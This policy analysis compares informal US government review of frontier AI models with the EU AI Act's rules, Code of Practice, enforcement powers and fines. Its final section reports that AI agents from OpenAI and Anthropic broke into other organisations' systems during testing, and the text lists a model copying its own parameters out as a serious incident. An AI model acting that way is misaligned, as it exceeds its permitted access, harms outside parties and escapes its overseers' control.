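On 29 September the president and six technology executives signed a short document that most reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Cato Institute calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The president called the accord "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

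The accord has no approval step, and on its face it moves away from the June practice. But it does not repeal the order, publish the framework or limit the use of export controls. The Cato Institute likes the accord's flexibility and notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive practices, might act against a company that breaks a public promise. But the institute also finds that the accord spells out duties for the companies and none for the government. A company cannot tell whether a clean audit would protect it from another order like the one in June.

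In October the president set up an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The same month, three agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among them.

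Some members of Congress want to replace the practice with law. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make NSA review compulsory for covered models. The agency would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would thus create a licence with a time limit on the agency's review, much like the American drug law of 1938.

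### Voluntary or not

The five questions about what makes a rule a licence give different answers for the order and for what officials did.

| Question | China's filing | Executive Order 14409 as written | US practice, June and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an authority say yes before release? | Yes in practice, for public services | No | Not for Fable's launch; yes for its return and for GPT-5.6's wide launch |
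| What does silence mean? | No launch, despite a limit of 30 working days on paper | Government access ends after 30 days at most | The model stays restricted |
| Is release without a yes an offence? | Yes; officials can order the service to close | No | Yes under the export controls; no known order bound OpenAI |
| Who has to prove what? | The company, against a published pass mark | Nobody | The company, against no published mark |
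| Could a company refuse and release anyway? | Not as a public service in China | Yes | No company openly tried |

The argument that the American review is a licence rests on the last row. Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together did. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing the government force a competitor's models offline, and every other developer could see this too. Conner worries more about abuse. With no published rules, a president could name one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold up a company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been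 legitimate and that another administration might also have taken it.

The Cato Institute also calls the US review "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes every kind of government vetting, but ranks this one below the FDA. An agency created by Congress must tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals, and the White House did none of these things. Anthropic got its models back through private negotiation over a complaint from another company, and the public learned of the complaint from the press.

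Cato goes too far when it says the episode shows that companies which do not submit to the tests will likely face retaliation. Anthropic had submitted to them. It says it gave the government weeks of access before the launch, yet it still faced export controls. This showed other developers that cooperating before launch gave no protection afterwards. The White House task force official's later remark about using export controls again on uncooperative companies is better evidence of a threat.

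Tillipman identifies federal procurement as another source of pressure, one that would remain even if officials never used export controls again. The frontier companies sell to the federal government and want to sell more. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but by then the other developers had seen what a dispute with the government could lead to. Agencies can also give bidders credit for having gone through the review and later make it a condition of bidding, so it can become a requirement without being called a licence. FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was eventually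 written into statute.

"De facto licence" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it not to, and OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. Fable's case differs because the government recalled a model already on sale and then made its return depend on permission. The label is harder to apply to models released after August, because the rules are secret and a developer that follows them need not tell anyone what the government asked for.

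### What a statute would have changed

Informal approval had worse faults than delay. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days and Fable 18, both less than the 30 days in the order. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, a provisional order served on 12 June could have kept Fable offline until 27 July, and Anthropic could have waited until 12 July for a decision even if it had requested a hearing immediately. A secretary who can settle a matter by telephone can act quickly, but nothing obliged Lutnick to do so. Cases that involve a famous company and hundreds of millions of users get a secretary's attention, and a smaller developer with the same problem might wait much longer.

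Criteria are harder to settle by statute, which can require officials to publish a standard but cannot tell them what it should be. China's example suggests that officials find it easier to publish a standard for forbidden speech than for dangerous abilities. There are also good reasons to keep part of a standard secret. Tillipman points out that companies would quickly learn to game a benchmark if they could see its prompts and scoring. The usual answer is to publish the method and threshold but keep the questions confidential. Tillipman would give that work to CAISI, with the NSA supplying the classified details.

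A duty to give written reasons would probably have made the biggest difference in June. The FRONTIER Act would have required the secretary to determine that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If eight other models could produce the same exploit, that finding would have been difficult to defend in writing. Written reasons would also have helped OpenAI, which could learn from Fable's return only that the government had accepted a better classifier and a list of promises.

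An appeal is the hardest thing to get under an informal process. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right enforceable in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims. A company that has agreed to a request, as OpenAI did, has no decision to appeal. Anthropic complied with the June letter on the day it arrived, while publicly calling it a misunderstanding. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

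## What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The EU's rules for these models are set out in a published law, whereas the US government keeps the terms of its review private. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models. The chapter applies to providers, meaning companies that put such a model on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, although they have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

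The articles are short, and the fullest official interpretation of them is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under the guidelines' simpler test, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. At the rate Heim and Koessler give for Nvidia's A100, a thousand of those chips would perform that many operations in under four days. But a model that only transcribes speech doesn't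 count even at 10^24 operations, and an unusually versatile model can count below the threshold.

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this definition. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, so a model can be subject to the EU's heaviest duties without being subject to any of California's. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review.

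A provider must count nearly all the computation that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. If it generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model whose answers the new one learned to imitate. Excluding the larger model leaves a gap in the count, since imitation can make a small model capable with little computation of its own.

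The Commission can close that gap by designating a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the European Commission, the criteria include the model's measured capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

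A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The guidelines usually count a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This protects the many businesses that adapt models for their own customers. It would probably also exempt someone who used a little extra training to strip the safeguards from a published model, although that can greatly change the risk.

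| Model | Test | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Above 10^23 operations, and generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content; an EU representative if the provider is based elsewhere |
| General-purpose and open-source | The same, with a free licence, public weights and no charge | Copyright policy and public summary |
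| Systemic risk, open or closed | Above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | All the duties in the first row, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |

The duties depend on "placing on the market", the Act's term for first making a model available in the EU. Selling access through a programming interface, posting the weights for download and putting the model into a chatbot all count. Using the model inside the company also counts if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

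Other internal use is generally exempt, but the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend that exemption to models with systemic risk. The document relies on a recital, a passage in the Act's preamble that carries less legal weight than an article. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model only for its own research could therefore argue that the Act doesn't yet apply to it.

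### Notification before training

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model crosses the threshold, or once the provider knows that it will. Companies reserve computing power well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate in advance the total computing power it will use.

Suppose a company decides on 1 February to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, starting on 1 March. It has to notify the Commission by 15 February. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. The company can start training on 1 March whether or not the Commission has replied. If its estimate had been below the threshold, it would have had to count operations during training and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total would cross the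 threshold.

The company may argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class, for example because it used a lot of computation inefficiently and expects the model to perform well below the leading models. The burden of proof is on the company. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for this. In the meantime, the company must meet the systemic-risk duties, but it doesn't have to delay the model's release.

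The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it, and can still classify the model as having systemic risk. It must also publish a list of such models while protecting trade secrets.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 sets four duties for providers of general-purpose models, which the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions. They must keep technical documentation on how they built and tested the model, including the data, computation and energy they used, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their work used. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Article 54 also requires providers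 based outside the EU to appoint an EU representative before placing a model on the market.

These duties concern information and copyright. They do not require a provider to check whether its model could, for example, help someone attack a power station.

Open-source providers are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, because anyone can examine a model whose weights and design are public. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary, since published weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so licences that limit use to research or require special permission above a certain number of users don't qualify. The provider also can't charge for the model, though it can sell optional support.

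A model with systemic risk gets no open-source exemption, whereas the unpublished American framework leaves open models out altogether.

### The added duties for systemic risk

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, and to attack it to find its weaknesses. The provider must do this before the model first goes on the market, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), but may do the testing itself.

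The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of these risks covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The list is broader than those in American bills, which mostly cover only mass casualties and very large losses.

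The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run and to continue through every later version by the same provider. Providers have to assess risks throughout, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. A provider that changes its model has to update the assessment but doesn't have to apply for permission, which avoids one of the difficulties with drug-style approval.

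The remaining duties are to secure the model and the computers it runs on, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Article 55 gives no number of days, unlike the American state laws. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The guidelines add serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about security incidents during their testing before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

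Article 55 doesn't set a level of risk above which a provider must withhold a model. The provider decides whether the risk is low enough to release it, at least until the Commission challenges that decision.

### The Code of Practice

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out specific steps for meeting these general duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk.

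The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to write two kinds of document. The framework covers the whole company and explains how it identifies systemic risks, how much risk it will accept, and who inside the company is responsible. The model report covers one model and gives its evaluation results, its safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory must have its framework in place and write the report before it puts the model on the market. It must send both documents to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the Office's approval to release the model.

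A signatory also promises not to release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable. It chooses its own standard of acceptable risk, as developers do under the American state laws, but the AI Office can see and question the standard and the reasoning behind it.

The Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. Signatories are supposed to have both their own staff and independent experts test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified experts and found none. The second exception may matter a good deal. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that the market for outside evaluators is still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent, and it promises to take this into account in enforcement.

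*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the Code, and Meta as the most prominent company that has not. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefits of signing for any chapter it leaves out.

Those benefits are mostly procedural. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine for a company that has carried them out. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show how it meets them by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. This gives companies a reason to sign, though Meta hasn't signed,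 which suggests that a large company can tolerate the extra scrutiny.

The Code is meant to be temporary. Once European standards bodies produce technical standards for models, a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a presumption the Code does not offer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and plans to use its formal powers where those dialogues are not enough.

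The formal powers begin with Article 91, which lets the Commission require documents and information. It sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks.

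Under *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and may appoint independent experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how far this access can go. Examiners can ask for the weights, the source code, the systems that run the model and the same access as the provider's own employees. They can also tell the provider to switch off any logging of what they do, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests. When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have worked for any provider in the previous 12 months, and the provider may object to an expert who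 does not seem independent enough. These experts would work for the Commission, unlike verifiers under the American FRONTIER Act, who would work for the developer.

*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and representation. The Commission can also request safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the strongest measure, but it has the loosest wording, since the only stated condition is that it be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect the Commission to justify it as proportionate. The provider can sometimes avoid these measures by offering commitments during talks, which the Commission can then make binding.

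Christoph compares these commitments to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their conduct. This approach is fast, but it may leave outsiders knowing little about how serious the original risk was.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases before it opens any proceedings, and these can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law. The second condition may add little in practice, because a provider whose model poses an urgent danger has probably also failed in its duty to reduce the risk. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

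A provider might challenge the legal basis of this power. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim orders, and Article 93 refers to requests. The regulation relies on clauses that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether those arrangements can include a power to block a model.

### Fines and the provider's defence

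The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*, as the European Commission publishes it. The percentage takes over at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €10 billion in sales could pay up to €300 million, and one with €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its sales. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, for refusing access to a model, and for failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. That last ground gives the "requests" in Article 93 their force. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 has one ceiling for every breach.)

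Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the evidence against it. Where documents contain other companies' secrets, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read them in full, but its own staff can't. The Commission generally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

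Providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance of products, according to a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Anthropic had no comparable published procedure when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. But the EU procedure protects providers mainly before a fine. The Commission can issue an interim order before it opens proceedings, and a provider's 21 days to reply begin only with the preliminary findings.

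The AI Office also has to find breaches. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office under Article 89, and a whistleblower tool lets employees report in confidence. Financial Express reported that the Commission added 38 staff to the Office as enforcement began. Christoph doubts that the unit for systemic-risk models is large enough, and cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

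### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The Act sets stricter requirements before sale for high-risk AI systems than for general-purpose models. An AI system is an application, such as a recruitment tool, and may have a general-purpose model inside it. The Act classes systems as high-risk according to their use. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone tools for employment, education, law enforcement, credit or biometric identification. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as toys and medical devices.

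Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the process of showing that the system meets the Act's requirements for its class. For most stand-alone systems the provider does the assessment itself, so the rule resembles a duty to test. Some systems can't be sold without a certificate from a notified body, like those that certify medical devices in the EU. This requirement is much closer to a licence than anything in the Act's chapter on models.

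An AI diagnostic tool may therefore need an outside certificate even though the far more capable model it runs on does not. This fits the AI Now Institute's view that review works best once someone has chosen a use for the AI.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, instead of August 2027. Some systems that public authorities use have until August 2030.

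The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would show companies how to comply and the national bodies that would supervise the assessments. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the readiness of the standards, but the final text set fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the standards slip again, companies will have to show that they meet requirements that are not yet fully specified, or the EU will have to legislate again.

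The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the August 2026 date for enforcing them. Those duties could start before standards were finished because a provider can show that it complies through the Code or its own methods. Conformity assessments are harder to introduce without standards, since a provider must show compliance before it can sell its product. A licence for frontier models faces the same difficulty, which in the EU delayed rules for products that are much easier to test.

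The amendments extended the AI Office's supervision to most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, although national authorities still supervise those used in areas such as law enforcement and finance. For example, the AI Office supervises both ChatGPT and the OpenAI model it runs on.

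## Whether the EU rules amount to a licence in practice

Formally, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are not a licence. A company has to notify the Commission of a model above the computation threshold, but it doesn't need a reply before training the model or putting it on the market. Releasing a model that no official has reviewed is not an offence, although the Commission can fine a provider that skips the required evaluation, hides a serious incident or refuses to hand over information.

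The burden of proof is split between the company and the Commission. The company has to show that a very large model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and be able to show that its safety measures meet the Act's requirements. The Commission has to justify a fine or a restriction. The model stays on sale during a dispute.

Nothing in the text of the AI Act would stop a developer from ignoring the AI Office and releasing a model, but it is harder to say whether a developer could do so in practice. A law with no approval step can still hold products back if companies fear what will happen after launch, and several features of the Act could have that effect.

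### How the duties could add up to a licence

The duties start long before launch, with notification around the start of training. A signatory of the Code of Practice also sends the AI Office a report on the model's dangers, which the Office can use as a starting point if it later decides to act against the model.

The standard is also vague, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks without saying how far. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal of December 2023, found the methods for benchmarking these models uncertain. The Commission, which enforces the rules, also fills in the gaps through published guidelines and other advice to companies. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that it had sent companies guidance on how outside experts should evaluate their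 models, along with formal requests for information, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Companies that receive guidance alongside a formal request will probably treat it as a rule.

Besides seeking a model's withdrawal, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so a company can face a large fine even if Europe is a small part of its business. If a company has annual sales of €20 billion, a fifth of them in the EU, the maximum fine is €600 million, or 15% of its annual EU sales.

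A cautious company might therefore ask the AI Office for its view before launching. Suppose that waiting two months for an answer costs the company €100 million in lost sales, and that launching without one might lead to the full 3% fine and a forced withdrawal, which together would cost €1 billion. Waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of that outcome by more than ten percentage points. (The euro figures are invented.) If all the leading developers reasoned this way, they would all wait for an approval that the law does not require.

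This argument is weakest on how much the Office's answer protects the company. The Act gives the Office no procedure for clearing a model, so an encouraging meeting would not prevent a later investigation, and an alert from the scientific panel could still set off an evaluation. The company may gain much less than ten points of safety from the answer. Signing the Code probably protects it more, and a company can sign without postponing anything.

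The vague standard also makes it harder for the Commission to fine providers. The Commission must show that a breach was intentional or negligent, and a provider that followed a reasonable reading of an unclear duty has a decent defence.

### Who has compared the Act to a licence

Comparisons between the EU rules and licensing predate the provisions on models. Stanford Law School's *The European Union's AI Bill* (2021) found that the risk categories in the Commission's first draft "sync with the AI licensing concept (think: permit)". That draft dealt only with applications. Legislators later extended the rules to the developers of the underlying models (Teichmann, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, 2026).

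They did so in 2023, and the draft caused some alarm. In response, Bjarnason explained in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models* that developers of foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models, would have to register them with documentation before making them available. The models would also have to pass benchmarks that did not exist yet. Bjarnason thought the draft would benefit research by making models more transparent. This version of the model rules came closest to a licence, but it would have been one only if officials could refuse a registration or decide that a model had failed the benchmarks. The final Act replaced registration with notification.

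Writers on the final text of the AI Act have mostly described it as early intervention. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, called it "a significant shift from reactive to proactive AI governance". Teichmann reads the Act as requiring model developers to put risk mitigation in place before release. Both descriptions are fair, but having to act early does not mean that developers need permission.

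Other commentators think the rules require very little. Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, wrote that complying with the transparency and safety parts of the Code "is easy", because a frontier model can fill in its own transparency forms and the safety checks add no cost beyond what developers already spend. If they are right, these duties could hardly delay a launch. They see copyright as the harder problem, because the obligations make training data scarcer and more expensive. Gstrein and colleagues doubted whether anyone could enforce the Act properly.

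Bruegel's point is convincing about the paperwork but less so about safety. A safety check is a light burden when the company decides what counts as enough, and a heavier one once the AI Office has views on who should run the tests and how long they should take.

### The case for a real licence

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale described the core of the Commission's draft AI Act as a "licensure" approach, but a "timid" one, and thought the EU should go much further. They were writing about high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or scoring students, not the general-purpose models underneath.

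They define a licence much as other advocates do. Before selling a high-risk system, the company would have to satisfy a public authority that the system was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and possible to correct. The authority or the company would then publish at least a summary of the justification.

Malgieri and Pasquale make the familiar argument that fines and lawsuits are weak, but they also point out that withdrawing a product can hurt its users, which supporters of recall powers tend to overlook. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they report that many users had come to depend on the products and suffered distress. The regulator could harm people either by acting or by doing nothing, and a check before release would have prevented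 that dilemma.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence for it. One of the two press reports cited on Replika has a headline about users whose chatbots had suddenly begun to reject them, so a change in the product may have upset them as much as the ban did. The argument is much stronger for a companion than for a coding tool, since programmers can usually switch to another tool.

They called the draft timid for three reasons. It required an assessment only for a fixed list of high-risk systems, which left out chatbots, emotion detection and deepfakes. The assessment covered things like accuracy and cybersecurity, but not fairness or data protection. And the assessment documents were confidential, so someone who got an unfair result from a system could not use them to challenge it.

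To fix this, Malgieri and Pasquale would borrow from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which requires whoever decides how to use the data to be able to prove compliance with a set of broad principles. They would turn that requirement into a presumption that an AI system is illegal until its provider has justified it.

They know this would be a lot to administer. They suggest starting with the largest companies, perhaps with systems that more than a million people use or are affected by, and extending the rules gradually. But they concede that size is a poor guide to danger, because a start-up that scores students can do serious harm. Licence fees could pay for the regulators. They accept the criticism that Europe's technical standards bodies are not equipped to judge civil rights questions, but would use them for now, until something better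 exists. They have yet to work out the grounds for refusing a licence or estimate what the first version would cost to run.

The first of those is again the lack of a standard. This is less of a problem for a hiring tool than for a frontier model, because an examiner can check a hiring tool for accuracy and equal treatment of men and women.

Malgieri and Pasquale also make the draft sound more like a licence than it was. They describe outside bodies verifying each system, under public supervision, as "a form of administrative pre-authorisation". That description fits the systems that need a certificate from a notified body, but not the stand-alone systems whose providers do their own assessments.

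Their paper also includes some history that fits awkwardly with their proposal. Before the GDPR, EU law allowed national authorities to demand prior approval for risky uses of data. Italy required it for sensitive data, and France for the automatic processing of genetic and biometric data, among other things. The GDPR has no such requirement, so European legislators moved from licensing to compliance rules in this field, as they had in telecommunications.

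### What the GDPR did to model releases

The GDPR shows how an EU law with no approval step can affect frontier models. The best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and compares when each reached Europe and the United States.

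| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came later than in the US, or never | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta's releases | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the model then ranked most capable | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

Even the 71-day delay was partial, because developers in the EU could build on Claude 3 Opus through its API from the same day as developers in the US.

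The percentages come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Together, these roughly match the 68 cases whose causes GovAI examined, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each case. It attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or a product that wasn't ready, which leaves three without a clear cause. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text models.

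GovAI calls these attributions tentative. The figure of 56 could be too high, because a company that holds back a model has a motive to blame the law and much less reason to announce that it is short of chips. The study would also miss a delay if a company held up a launch everywhere until its European paperwork was ready, because the American and European dates would match.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays, but its data stop in May 2026. By then the duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and the Commission could not yet investigate anyone, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The argument that the Act works as a licence depends on companies fearing those powers, so a study of the period before the Commission had them can't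 refute it. GovAI also cautioned that enforcement might create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*).

The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, yet companies held back more models from the EU than from the UK. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU, and to EU regulators taking longer to explain how the law applies to language models. How officials use a law may therefore matter more than its text, and a vague duty that is actively enforced can delay a product without any licence. Article 55 is a vague duty that officials have been able to enforce since August 2026.

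However, the delays became rarer as companies gained experience and regulators clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not hold back any public releases from Europe, even though the AI Act's duties already applied. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle to European access, since US export controls took both Fable and Mythos offline.

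John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable, but the study measures only the delays and does not estimate how much privacy Europeans gained from the rules that caused them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

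So far the Commission has enforced the model rules by asking questions. Before August, the AI Office relied on informal talks, an approach that Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes as "very cooperative". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises an interview in which Virkkunen explained that the formal requests in late August did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This is the nearest thing yet to companies seeking informal assurance from the regulator, since early talks seem to have spared some of them a formal request. But there is no sign that any of them postponed a launch to hold those talks.

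Virkkunen later gave rough numbers. About ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 got questions on copyright and training data, TVN24 reports. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. (Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, which is probably the total for both.)

The copyright requests are fairly good evidence against a de facto licence. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found 39 of the compulsory summaries of training content in the week that enforcement began, and judged that another 20 models available in Europe should have had one. It left out models that have until 2027 to comply. The Commission responded by writing to companies, and has not announced the withdrawal of any model.

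The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported in October that the Commission was looking into both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

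ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had been reporting incidents, but said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing.

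Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The companies may have a defence, because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites a Commission official's view that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market.

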